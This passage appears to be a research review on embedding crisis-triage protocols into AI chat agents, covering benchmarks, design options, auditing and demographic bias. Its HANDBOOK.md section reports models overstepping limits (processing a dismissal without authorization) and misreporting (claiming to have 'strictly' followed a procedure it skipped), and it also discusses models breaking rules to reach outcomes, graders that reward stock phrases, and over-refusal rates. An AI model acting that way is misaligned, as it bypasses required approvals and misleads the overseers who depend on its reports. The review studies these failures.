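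The protocol made a large difference whether the level was supplied or the model chose it. Problems fell significantly in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when the level was supplied, and in 22 when the model chose. Both exceptions were on X. Gemini 3.8 Flash had problems in 16.9% of replies at baseline, 16.5% when it chose the level and 2.1% when the level was supplied. When it chose, the share of replies that overlooked distress also rose from 7.8% to 15.2%, probably because it ranked many short posts as standard and then followed the instruction not to raise suicide. If so, following the protocol at the wrong level did more harm than having no protocol.

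On the self-harm collection, however, seven of the eight models had slightly more problems with a supplied level than when they chose their own. Posts in that collection were labeled "elevated", and some may have fit "crisis" better. Call-takers can have the same trouble when a protocol assigns a level regardless of what the caller said.

The protocol also reduced refusals, such as "I can't help with that". On the Reddit posts, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21.5% of the time at baseline, 10.7% when it chose the level itself and 0.7% when the level was supplied. Stopping refusals did not by itself improve the replies. When Goel and colleagues suppressed the internal pattern behind refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, refusals almost vanished in a sample chosen to include many refusals, but problem replies rose from 48% to 72%.

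This is good evidence that a short protocol can change what a model does after a disclosure, but weaker evidence that the model triages well. The models did not state the levels they chose, so the scores measure the replies and not whether each level was right. The posts all came from collections about suicide or self-harm, so treating every post as a crisis might have scored well. A short reply with fixed contents also gives a checker less to object to, even if a real user would find it cold.

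### Choosing the level

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) did measure the choice of level in *Beyond the Flag*. A psychiatrist sorted 516 Reddit posts into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or imminent danger. The study compared the psychiatrist's ratings with the output of OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for self-harm content, and of language models given a short clinical description of each level.

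The moderation tool matched the psychiatrist on 49% of posts, and the best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched on 59%. The model's advantage was larger on a measure that gives all four levels equal weight (0.56 compared with 0.40). The moderation tool tended to assign posts to the highest level, including 69 of the 123 posts in the second-highest level. This would matter if only the highest level brought an urgent response.

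Even the best result is modest, and the comparison favored the clinical prompt because the psychiatrist who wrote it also labeled the posts. Most of the model's errors were small, with 89% of its choices within one level of the psychiatrist's. In Stockholm, call-takers using their usual protocol agreed with an expert panel on 55% of simulated calls. The tasks are too different to say that the model is better, but both the model and the call-takers missed the exact level nearly half the time.

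Krishnan and colleagues also tried a rule that dispatchers would recognize, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the higher level when it was unsure between two neighboring ones. Exact matches rose from 51.4% to 53.1%, and choices within one level from 88.4% to 90.7%. Those gains are small enough to be chance. Even with the instruction, the model gave the top level to only 94 of the 212 posts that belonged there. The instruction applies only when a model is unsure, so it cannot correct mistakes the model makes with confidence.

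The mix of posts also favored that rule. The psychiatrist had put 65% of them in the top two levels, so leaning toward a higher level was usually right. Few ordinary chatbot users are in danger, so the same rule would often raise false alarms among them. It is better suited to deciding when to ask another question than when to alert somebody.

Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step cut its exact matches on the Reddit posts from 59% to 45%, but raised them from 72% to 77% on 405 short sentences written by a clinician. The researchers suspect that reasoning helps with a short, clear message but lets the model drift from the criteria in a long story. That would be a problem because distressed users often tell long stories.

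Machines show a similar weakness with physical emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health product on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care. It handled familiar emergencies such as stroke well, but in some cases of a dangerous diabetes complication it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. Emergency call-takers face the same risk when someone calls on a patient's behalf.

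ChatGPT Health also has a banner that points users to crisis help. In the test, the banner appeared more reliably when users with suicidal thoughts described no specific method than when they described one, even though a specific method usually means greater danger.

DistressBench found a similar mismatch in a safety filter. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty last reply in 7.5% of runs, including 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic or the service they used to reach the model was blocking the replies, and the consumer app may behave differently. The newer Fable 5.1 returned an empty last reply in 1.7% of runs. A test that counted empty replies as safe refusals would have missed the problem.

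### Which step fails most

The DistressBench counts make it possible to compare recognition with action. The gap applies to 713 conversations, which 25 models each ran three times, for a total of 53,475 replies:

| | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a recognition criterion | 17,138 | 32% |
| Recognized the distress but missed a resource criterion | 12,824 | 24% |
| Met all the criteria for both | 23,513 | 44% |

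By this count, recognition fails more often than action, even though the study's headline is about action. But clinicians agreed least about recognition, largely because the criteria did not say whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply respond to it. Some of the 17,138 replies may therefore have helped the user without naming the problem. If the sample of 200 is typical, only about 1.3% of all replies recognized the distress but never offered any way to reach a person.

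The most consistent weakness is therefore in deciding how much help a particular user needs, the step between recognizing distress and acting on it. This would explain why models give generic resources, why they defend leaving out specific ones, and why labels without a protocol led to wrong advice. At this step, the best model in the Reddit comparison matched the psychiatrist only 59% of the time.

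Recognition could still be the bigger problem for ambiguous distress. In 77% of the DistressBench conversations, the user states the distress openly, and the posts in the protocol experiment came from people already writing about suicide or self-harm. The user with the letter hasn't stated any distress or written about suicide or self-harm. To find out which step fails for such a user, a developer would need the model to record its chosen level before it replies, so that a clinician can check the level and the reply separately.

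## Building a call-taking protocol into a language model

In many dispatch centers, software shows the next question and works out the code while the call-taker does the talking. A language model could do all of these jobs or only some of them. A developer can divide the work in four ways:

| Design | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt | The written protocol and the conversation | A reply, plus a level if the prompt asks for one |
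| Separate classifier | The conversation | A level, which a second model uses to write the reply |
| Software that holds the question order | The user's latest answer and a record of earlier ones | The next question or a level, which the model puts into words |
| Training on simulated calls | Practice conversations and a grader that applies the protocol | A model with new habits, which may not need the protocol in its prompt |

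### The protocol in the prompt

The simplest design puts the protocol into the instructions that the model reads before each reply. Nothing outside the model checks whether it followed them. This design can work well for a short protocol and a single message, as in the experiment by Goel and colleagues, where it reduced problem replies in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Long procedures are much harder for models to follow. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tested models on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. A run passed only if the model did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of its runs. Allowing one mistake per run roughly doubled the leading models' scores, which means many of their failed runs had only one mistake. But the missed item was often a safeguard, such as an approval.

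Two of the failures would be dangerous in triage. In one task, only two named people could authorize a dismissal. GPT-5.5 searched for their authorization, found none and processed the dismissal anyway. In another, Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted an insurance request without opening the lab report, which was one day too old, and then reported that it had "strictly" followed the procedure. A chat agent could likewise ask whether a user is safe, get no clear answer, carry on as if the answer were yes, and log a completed safety check.

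The 36.2% figure is probably too pessimistic, because a distress protocol might fit on one page and newer models are available. But long conversations also cause problems. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on six customer-service procedures. Scores typically peaked around the fifth turn and had dropped by the fifteenth. In one scenario they fell from about 63 to 57 out of 100 after the tenth turn. The user who has been writing for a week about a lost job would be far past the tenth turn.

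Small error rates also compound across steps. If errors are independent, a model that follows each step correctly 97% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 74% of the time.

A correct result does not prove that the model followed the procedure. *BABA-Bench* (2026) ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases based on real patient-advocacy work and found that the models often reached the right outcome by breaking a rule. An agent that picks the right triage level without asking the safety question has guessed, and may pick the wrong level on the next call.

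### A separate classifier

In the second design, one model reads the conversation and produces only a level. Another model writes the reply, using the instructions for that level. Clinicians can then check the two separately.

Written guidelines help here as well. Franke, Reuter-Oppermann and Mentler (2026), in *Potential of LLMs in Supporting Call-taking Processes of Emergency Dispatch Centers*, had GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read transcripts of emergency calls and rate how critical each call was. The models did well without detailed guidelines and significantly better with well-designed ones. The task is harder for an agent's classifier, because it must assign a rating partway through a conversation, perhaps before anyone has asked the important question.

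The reply can also be wrong even when the classifier is right. In the more complicated scenarios that Shi and colleagues tested, models often identified the customer's situation correctly but then chose the wrong action. Assigning a level is therefore of little use without a fixed list of actions for that level.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DispatchMAS*, combined a classifier with protocols in the prompt. In their simulation, one language model plays a 911 caller and another plays the dispatcher. The system covers 32 chief complaints, taken mainly from a US national curriculum for dispatchers, and uses hospital records to create the patients. It has six types of caller:

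- the patient
- a bystander
- a relative or friend
- several callers at once
- someone who may have caused the emergency
- someone who does not speak the dispatcher's language well

Each call has six phases: taking the first details, assessing the scene, sending help, passing on updates, giving instructions and closing the call. After every turn, a small classifier labels the whole conversation so far with one of the 32 complaints or "Lack of Information". When the label is a complaint, the system adds that complaint's protocol to the dispatcher model's prompt. The dispatcher model therefore does not need all 32 protocols at once, and the label can change as the caller says more.

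Four physicians rated 100 of these simulated calls. The dispatcher model contacted the right other services in 94% of them, gave advice in 91%, and told the caller to call back if necessary in 97%. The physicians were less impressed by the number of questions, which they rated only middling in 37% of calls. Li and colleagues also found cases of "question overload" and of "premature misclassification", in which the system settled on a complaint too early.

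The study shows that a language model can hold a plausible dispatch conversation, but not that it triages correctly. The physicians' form had no question about whether the priority was right, and the study did not compare the dispatcher model with one that lacked the protocols. Both models also drew on the same few transcripts of real 911 calls, which may have made the caller's words unusually easy for the dispatcher model to process.

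### Software that holds the question order

The third design is the closest to a dispatch center with scripted software. Ordinary software stores the questions and the rules that connect them. It gives the model one question, which the model fits into the conversation. The model then converts the user's reply into one of a few permitted values, such as "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not answered". The software uses that value to look up the next question or the level.

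*Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025) describes a simple version for a 23-item psychiatric questionnaire. The agent takes the items one at a time, rephrases each in conversational language, and checks whether the person has sufficiently addressed it before moving on.

A developer could instead let the model choose the next question. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) compares a fixed order that puts safety questions early with a model that picks whichever question seems most likely to produce new information. The second approach is a problem for triage because most users would predictably answer "no" to a suicide question, so the model is likely to skip it.

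To test the effect of controlling the order, Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials of business procedures. Four models got either the whole procedure in the prompt or one step at a time from software:

| | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used at least half of the expected tools | 76% to 95% | 95% to 99% |
| Runs that got the right answer without following the procedure | 2.1% to 4.5% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
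| Right answer *and* procedure followed, smallest model | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Right answer *and* procedure followed, strongest model | 85.5% | 83.8% |

The second row doesn't show a much larger problem in one procedure, which involved checking a business's identity. With the whole procedure in its prompt, the strongest model skipped every required check in 48% of the cases it got right.

Using half of the expected tools is a lenient standard. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, two of the four models did slightly worse when given one step at a time, although the benchmark does not list exactly which tools each task needs. The stepwise method also cost two to three times as much, and on one procedure that required looking ahead, it lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Their software released the steps but did not choose between branches. A triage protocol branches after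 almost every answer, so its software would also have to choose the next step.

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested software that does this, using 703 simulated customer-service conversations. A conversation scored zero if the agent left out, added or misplaced a single action. These are the average scores for GPT-4o, out of 1:

| | Whole procedure in the prompt | Software chooses the next step |
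|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A tool fails | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| The user does not give required information | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The software made a large difference when something went wrong but none when everything went smoothly. Agents given the whole procedure in the prompt often went ahead without the missing information. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but newer models made the same kind of mistake with the company handbooks. The last row shows that software only partly solves the problem of users withholding information, which people in ambiguous distress commonly do.

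Software can guarantee that the agent asks a question, but not that the model interprets the answer correctly. "Not really lol" could be a denial or an evasion. The protocol can also be faulty. In one of Schabert and Peters' procedures, two rules were in the wrong order, so the model escalated cases before checking whether they were already resolved. Because the software had logged each step, an automated editor found the fault and reordered the rules within a minute. This is an advantage of the design, though a clinician should approve any such change to a triage protocol.

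### Simulated callers in Nashville

A simulated caller is a language model playing a part, with instructions that typically describe an emergency, a personality and what the caller knows. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports on six months of using simulated callers to train human call-takers in Nashville. Trainees talk to the callers over the same telephone equipment they use at work. The system began with 57 types of incident and has 100 caller profiles that combine age, emotional state, language ability and vulnerabilities such as cognitive impairment. In all, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions.

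After trainers tried an early version, the researchers learned that variety among callers mattered more than variety among incidents. They had first assumed that more types of incident would mean better training. A calm English speaker reporting a heart attack and a panicked caller with little English require different skills. A chat agent probably also needs different skills for different users, so it should practice with users who joke, change the subject or give one-word answers, as well as with different kinds of crisis.

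Of the errors trainees reported, 28% were their own mistakes, which they had blamed on the system. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but the recording showed that the trainee had asked for the address and never confirmed it. A chat agent's record similarly needs separate entries for whether the agent asked a question and whether the user answered it.

Feedback also affected whether trainees finished their sessions. The system originally listed only what they had missed. After it began to list what they had done well too, the share who finished the hardest sessions rose from 76% to 89%. Chen and Ma did not measure whether trainees later did better on live calls, which is what the center most needs to know.

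Nashville's system for scoring trainees divides the work in a similar way to the third design. A model answers narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and fixed rules combine the answers.

### Training on simulated calls

The fourth design uses simulated users to train the agent itself. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one common method. The agent has several complete conversations with a simulated user about the same task, and a grader scores each one. Training then makes the agent's replies in the higher-scoring conversations more likely and those in the lower-scoring ones less likely.

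Suppose four conversations score 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 against the protocol. The average is 5, so training reinforces the replies in the last two. Training uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so if the conversation that scored 8 contained a stock phrase that the grader happens to score highly, training reinforces that phrase too.

Using a different grader for the final test helps expose this. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained a caregiving agent with rewards for moving a patient toward a concrete care step without going in circles. One company's model graded the training conversations, and another's graded the test.

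Adding another grader does not make simulated users more realistic, though. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people carrying out 165 customer-service tasks with 31 models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information too early, and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with them than with people. This difference could be larger for distressed users, who may hide what matters most.

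Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulated user affects an assistant's training. They first trained a small assistant against a model that was simply told to act like a user. The assistant learned to score better with that simulator, but in a study with 283 people it won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. Training against a simulator tuned on real users' messages raised the win rate to 58%.

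These were ordinary conversations, and nobody knows whether the same gain would appear with distressed users. To find out, a developer would need real messages from people in crisis, which are scarce and very private.

Researchers have tried to make simulated users in distress more realistic in other ways. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), four counselors scored simulated clients' replies, and the researchers used the scores to train clients that resist help more convincingly. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) assigns each simulated user one of four risk levels and one of three levels of openness, and uses three different models to play them. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) start with mundane requests, such as sleep tips, and gradually drop hints about their situation. These methods seem useful, but only a comparison with real users can show whether they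 are enough.

The agent may also learn to recite the script. If every practice user is in danger, the agent can get full marks by asking everyone about suicide, and it may later ask someone who only wants help choosing a font. The practice set therefore needs many ordinary users, and the grader should take off points for unnecessary questions. The developer should also test the agent with a changed protocol, as Panavas and colleagues did when they altered the rules in every handbook so that a model could not pass from memory.

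Changing a protocol that was trained into a model requires retraining the model, whereas the third design requires only an edit to a table. Training is better used to improve how a model phrases questions and interprets answers than to store the protocol.

### A late-night message

Here is how the third design could handle an ambiguous message. At 2 a.m., a user in the United States writes, "cant sleep again. so tired of all of it, i just want it to stop". The message may express exhaustion or suicidal intent. The Columbia scale, the questionnaire used on Lebanon's suicide prevention line, counts a wish to fall asleep and never wake up as the lowest level of suicidal thinking, and this message is vaguer than that.

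A classifier with a low threshold picks out the message and starts the protocol, since a false alarm here costs only one question. The model writes a short, natural lead-in, such as "That sounds exhausting, and I want to make sure I understand." It then asks the entry question, which clinicians have written in advance and the model may not reword:

"Are you having thoughts of suicide tonight? It's okay to say you're not sure."

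The levels in this table come from the protocol that Goel and colleagues tested:

| User's answer | Value | Level | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no, the baby's teething and ive slept 3 hours since sunday" | No | Standard | Thanks the user for answering and helps them plan some rest |
| "yeah. its worse tonight" | Yes | Crisis | States the concern, gives 988 for a call or text, and asks whether they have done anything to hurt themselves tonight |
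| "idk. doesnt matter" | Unclear | Elevated | Says that it does matter, mentions 988, and asks once more: "Is part of you thinking about ending your life?" |

If the user answers "yes", the agent should ask the question about tonight before anything else. If the user has already hurt themselves, the agent should stop asking questions and help them reach 911. Otherwise, it can offer to connect them with a counselor.

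The "no" branch is more lenient than the Columbia screener. *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025) shows that someone who denies suicidal thoughts skips the next few questions but always gets the last one, which asks about past suicidal behavior. The agent leaves that question out because asking it of every tired parent would probably annoy a lot of people. Clinicians would have to decide whether leaving it out is an acceptable risk.

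For the "unclear" branch, *PsyInterviewee* (2026) sensibly requires its interviewer model to treat an uncertain answer as unresolved, not as a "yes" or a "no", and to avoid pressing the person for disclosure. The agent in this example therefore asks only once more. After a second vague answer, or if the user closes the window, the software sends the conversation to a human reviewer and keeps the question open.

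Suppose the user's second answer is a request to change the subject. The stored record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "i just want it to stop", 2:04 a.m. |
| Questions asked | Entry question and its one repeat |
| User's words | "idk. doesnt matter"; "can we talk about something else" |
| Value | Unclear, twice |
| Level and reason | Elevated: asked directly, the user did not deny suicidal thoughts |
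| Facts against | Several nights of poor sleep; mentioned plans for the weekend |
| Still unknown | Whether the user is safe tonight |
| Next step | Human review now; ask again once when the user next writes |

A change of subject is a good test of any design. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), simulated users disclose suicidal thoughts, turn down a referral, and then send ten lines about medieval history. A model given only a prompt may lose track of the safety question as the conversation continues. The third design keeps the record separate from the conversation, so the question stays open however long the user talks about history.

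### Would the question drive people away?

The main objection to such a protocol is that scripted questions feel cold. Someone who confides in a chatbot at 2 a.m. and gets a reply that reads like a form may close the window and not come back.

Little evidence supports the older worry that asking about suicide could put the idea in someone's head. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould and colleagues randomly assigned 2,342 high school students in New York State to take a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among depressed students, those who had been asked seemed slightly less distressed. A later review by Dazzi and colleagues, *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014), covered 13 studies,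 none of which found a significant increase in suicidal thoughts.

Evidence from crisis lines suggests that structure and warmth can go together. *Which Helper Behaviors and Intervention Styles Are Related to Better Short-Term Outcomes in Telephone Crisis Intervention?* (Mishara et al., 2007) examined 1,431 monitored crisis calls. Callers tended to do better when helpers showed empathy and respect and worked through the problem with them. Active listening alone had no clear link to better outcomes. The study was observational, so friendlier callers may have brought out more empathy. The 988 Lifeline already combines required questions with free wording.

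Students filling in a survey and people who have called a crisis line expect questions, but a chatbot user may not. These studies did not measure whether a direct question makes such a user leave. There is therefore strong evidence that asking directly does no harm, but only weak evidence that chatbot users will stay to answer.

A developer could measure this fairly easily. Every user whose message triggers the protocol would get the entry question, but the developer would randomly vary either the lead-in or whether the question comes at once or one message later. The developer would then count how many users in each group answered, left or came back the next day, and could compare the share who left with the limits calculated earlier.

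The script in the example should also feel less like a form because so little of it is fixed.

### When the conversation seems to be going well

A fluent model can also make the opposite mistake and never ask its safety questions, because the conversation is pleasant and the user seems better. A reviewer might not notice, since a kind tone is no evidence that the agent has done its safety check. Shi and colleagues found that when simulated customers became more hostile, models followed the procedure less well but stayed just as polite.

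Users can encourage this mistake by saying that they are fine. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for it with a simulated user who goes through a crisis after 30 sessions with an assistant. In some later conversations, the user claims to have recovered but still shows signs of distress. The easy reply is to say that's good to hear and move on, and the test is whether the model accepts the claim.

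In the third design, the software keeps the safety question open until it has an answer. However, the model still judges what counts as an answer, and it could infer a "no" from a cheerful message. To prevent this, the software could require the model to quote the user's exact words that answer the question, then check that the user wrote them. "Feeling better, thanks! so about that recipe" contains no answer about suicide, so the question should stay open. The software can confirm only that the quoted words are in the conversation. The model still judges whether they answer the question, so clinicians would need to check a sample of its judgments.

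## Auditing an agent's triage

Anyone who checks an agent's judgments has to decide how many conversations to read, which ones, and what counts as a mistake. Dispatch centers made these decisions long ago for their own calls. They mostly check whether the call-taker followed the protocol.

### How dispatch centers score their calls

At a center that uses MPDS, a reviewer listens to a recording, checks each question and instruction against the IAED's standards, and marks each departure as a minor, moderate, major or critical deviation. Braunschweiger (2016), in *The Dreaded Word 'Non-Compliant'*, compares a minor deviation to rolling through a stop sign at an empty intersection, and a moderate one to driving 15% over the speed limit. A call with no deviations counts as "high compliance", and a call with up to four minor ones can still be "compliant". The lower grades are partial compliance,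 low compliance and non-compliant. The call-taker then gets a report listing what to do differently.

An accredited center has to keep its monthly averages within set limits. A certificate issued in January 2026 by the International Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch (2026), the IAED's medical branch, gives the current ones:

| | Limit |
|---|---|
| Calls with partial compliance | 10% |
| Calls with low compliance | 10% |
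| Non-compliant calls | 7% |
| Critical, major, moderate and minor deviations | 3% each |

Accreditation also tests the reviewers. Rozek (2021), in *Board of Accreditation Review*, assessed Confire, an agency that handled about 120,000 calls a year and had to review 267 a month. Confire submitted 25 recordings, 22 of them chosen at random, and Rozek scored them again. Rozek's scores matched Confire's on 23. In one of the other two, a stray space in a code had lowered the call-taker's score by two grades.

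Confire also had to show that under-response and over-response each occurred in no more than 5% of cases. This limit must measure something different from Quebec's overtriage rate of about 75%. It makes sense only as a comparison between the code the call-taker chose and the code the protocol prescribes for the caller's answers, whereas overtriage compares the code with the patient's actual condition. A center can therefore meet the limit even if three-quarters of its urgent calls turn out not to be emergencies.

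The Cincinnati Emergency Communications Center, which took Kyle Plush's calls, publishes its compliance scores. It reviewed about 145 medical calls a month, and over six months the monthly non-compliant share ranged from 4% to 17%. In a sample that small, a true rate of 7% will usually produce a monthly figure between 3% and 11%. The 17% therefore probably reflected a real problem, but a change from 8% to 4% may be due to chance. By April 2026, the center had earned accreditation for both medical and police dispatch.

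### Does following the script help the patient?

Cincinnati warns that a "non-compliant" call did not necessarily involve a serious error or a bad outcome. A call can also follow the script and still end in a death.

The 18 possibly preventable deaths in the Danish audit followed both kinds of call. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch* (Andersen, Johnsen and colleagues, 2014) started from 94,488 callers whom call-takers had ranked below the top level. Three outside doctors reviewed the cases of 152 callers who died the same day. They judged that none of the deaths was definitely preventable, but that a more urgent response might have prevented 18.

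In 13 of the 18 cases, the call-taker did not use the protocol or used it wrongly. One man said twice that his 77-year-old mother was having severe trouble breathing, but the call-taker coded the call as a possible broken arm. In the other five, the call-taker responded adequately to what the caller said. A nurse followed the protocol for a 62-year-old woman with gradually worsening breathing and ranked her below the top level. The woman was turning blue when the ambulance arrived, and she died.

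Call-takers misused the protocol in 13 of the 18 cases, but the doctors did not check how often they misused it in calls that ended well. If that share was also around 70%, the 13 cases would not be evidence for following the protocol. The doctors also knew that every patient had died, which makes mistakes easier to see.

The IAED's own evidence is about whether call-takers choose the correct code. Scott (2023), in *Quality Assurance*, reports that call-takers in Los Angeles in 1990 chose the correct code in 93.2% of the calls where they followed the protocol's questions most closely and 36.5% of the calls where they followed them least. This comparison is partly circular, because the answers to those questions define the correct code.

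Cardiac arrest is a better test, since a delay harms the patient directly. Byrsell, Claesson and colleagues (2021), in *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals*, listened to recordings of 936 arrests:

| | Goal | Sweden, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests the dispatcher recognized | 75% | 79% |
| The same, leaving out calls with barriers such as a hang-up | 95% | 85% |
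| Recognized patients who got compressions on the dispatcher's instructions | 75% | 61% |
| Median time to recognition | Under 60 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Median time to the first guided compression | Under 90 seconds | 240 seconds |

Byrsell and colleagues estimate that 73 more patients in the sample would have survived if everyone eligible had received compressions within 90 seconds. They base this on the difference in survival between patients who received them that quickly (20%) and the rest (about 6%). But the faster group had only about 30 patients, so the 20% represents roughly six people. Callers in that group may also have been calmer or better trained. Survival was 7% whether or not the dispatcher had recognized the arrest, though again the numbers were small.

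Other research supports this but is not conclusive. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* lists poor protocol adherence among the main reasons call-takers miss cardiac arrests. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* cites a study linking each 30-second delay in detection to 3% fewer good neurological recoveries. As late as 2013, the systematic review *Adherence to guidelines and protocols in the prehospital and emergency care setting* found no dispatch studies that met its criteria.

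Better compliance therefore improves coding, probably improves recognition, and may improve survival, but only if the script is good. Los Angeles got callers to start chest compressions sooner by replacing its script, and compliance scores would not have shown that the script needed replacing.

### Rules that software can check

Reviewers at Nashville's emergency call center can cover only 3.32% of calls, because each review takes 11.5 minutes on average. In *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) automated these reviews. They worked with the center's staff to turn its manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions under which it applies, and wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen.

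Take the rule "if the caller reports no breathing, CPR instructions begin within 60 seconds." Let N mean that the caller reports no breathing, C that the call-taker begins CPR instructions, and T the end of the call. The rule is then

□[0, T] (N → ◇[0, 60] C)

The square means "at every moment" in the interval after it, the arrow means "if, then", and the diamond means "at some moment" in its own interval, which is counted from when N happens. If the caller reports no breathing at second 20, the instructions must start by second 80. If they start at second 95, the call misses the deadline by 15 seconds. LogiDebrief's own rules often count conversation turns instead of seconds, for example by requiring the call-taker to ask for the address within the first few turns.

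As in Nashville's scoring of trainees, the language model answers only narrow questions. It first identifies which services the call needs, the type of incident, and whether anyone needs immediate help such as CPR. The software then drops the rules that do not apply, checks the rest, and fills in the same form a human reviewer would. The form allows the entry "refused", so a call-taker does not lose credit when a caller will not give an address.

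Chen and colleagues compared the results with expert reviews of 1,244 real calls. The table gives F1 scores, which fall both when a system finds things that aren't there and when it misses things that are. Both columns used GPT-4o:

| | Model with manuals and worked examples | LogiDebrief |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that apply to every call | 88.2% | 95.9% |
| Checks that depend on the call | 87.8% | 94.4% |
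| Entire form correct | 58.9% | 94.3% |

The figure in the last row is surprisingly high. If a form had ten checks and each was independently right 95% of the time, only 60% of forms would be entirely correct. LogiDebrief's mistakes must therefore cluster in a few calls, perhaps those where it misclassified the incident and applied the wrong rules. The logic also cannot make up for a weak model. With a small version of Llama 3.2, only 58.8% of forms were entirely correct.

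Professional call-takers make few mistakes, so real calls are a weak test of whether LogiDebrief catches them. Chen and colleagues therefore added 13,200 simulated calls in which scripted call-takers left out known steps. LogiDebrief with GPT-4o scored about the same on these as on the real calls.

The formula is also true of every call in which nobody mentions breathing, so a call-taker who never asks about it would pass. Nashville closes this loophole with a separate rule that the call-taker must check the patient's breathing in any medical emergency.

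### The same method in an agent's log

An agent's log suits this method well, since it already contains the exact words and times. Here is how it could apply to the user who wrote at 2:04 a.m. that they "just want it to stop", with invented times for the later events:

| Rule | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After a flagged message, the next reply contains the entry question, word for word | Asked at 2:04 | Yes |
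| After an unclear answer, the next reply mentions 988 and asks once more | Both at 2:06 | Yes |
| After a "yes", the next reply asks whether the user has hurt themselves tonight | No "yes" | Not applicable |
| After a second unclear answer, a person opens the conversation within 60 minutes | Sent at 2:09, opened at 3:31 | No |
| The agent says it has contacted someone only if the log shows an alert | No such statement | Yes |

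The agent did what it was supposed to do here, but the human reviewer was 22 minutes late. An audit of the model's replies alone would have missed the delay. Ordinary software can check the first and fourth rules from the text and the times, but the others need a model or a person to interpret what someone wrote.

The loophole is more serious for an agent than for a call-taker. The first rule applies only after a flagged message, so a conversation the agent never flagged passes every check. The developer could begin the rule with "after any message that may signal danger", but then something other than the agent has to find those messages. If the same model looks for them, it will probably miss the ones the agent missed.

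### Bias in ambiguous cases

An agent may also overlook some groups of people more than others. Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested eleven language models for this in May 2026, in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They wrote 15 pairs of police call transcripts. In the pairs about religion and race, one version mentioned, for example, a turban or a Black man, and the other left the detail out. In the pairs about gender, one version had a woman where the other had a man. Each model ranked every transcript on a five-level scale, 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 rankings across all the models.

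In the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the detail changed the ranking by 0.015 of a level on average. In the nine ambiguous scenarios, such as a man loitering near a monument, the average change was 0.207, about 14 times as much. In 34 cases, a model's average ranking of a scenario in one language changed by at least half a level, and all of these involved ambiguous scenarios.

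Some of the changes went against stereotype. Signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency of an abandoned bag in the subway by 0.39 of a level in English, but lowered the urgency of the man at the monument by 1.7 levels for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and by 2 in Mandarin. When a caller reported being followed home, models treated the call as less urgent if the follower was a Black man. If an audit only averaged these results, opposite errors would cancel out.

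The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English. Testing an agent only in English would therefore have understated the gender effect in Mandarin by about half.

The study has only nine ambiguous scenarios, and the 30 repeats used ten different openings and closings, so its significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. It also can't show which of two rankings was right. But the pattern is worrying for an agent, whose hardest cases are ambiguous by definition.

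In *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026), Goel, Nguyen and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, then had six models reply to each version. On posts about suicide or self-harm, each model recognized the risk and gave crisis resources at rates that differed by less than 2% between marginalized and majority identities.

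Gemini 3.8 Flash's explanation of the distress changed with the writer's identity. On the self-harm posts, it attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies when that identity was marginalized and 0.3% when it was not. For immigrants, the figure was 34%. In one pair of replies, a writer's "financial worries" became "your immigration status". Yet immigrants were among the least likely to be offered a resource meant for them. If an agent put an invented cause like this in its triage record, a human reviewer could end up looking for the wrong problem.

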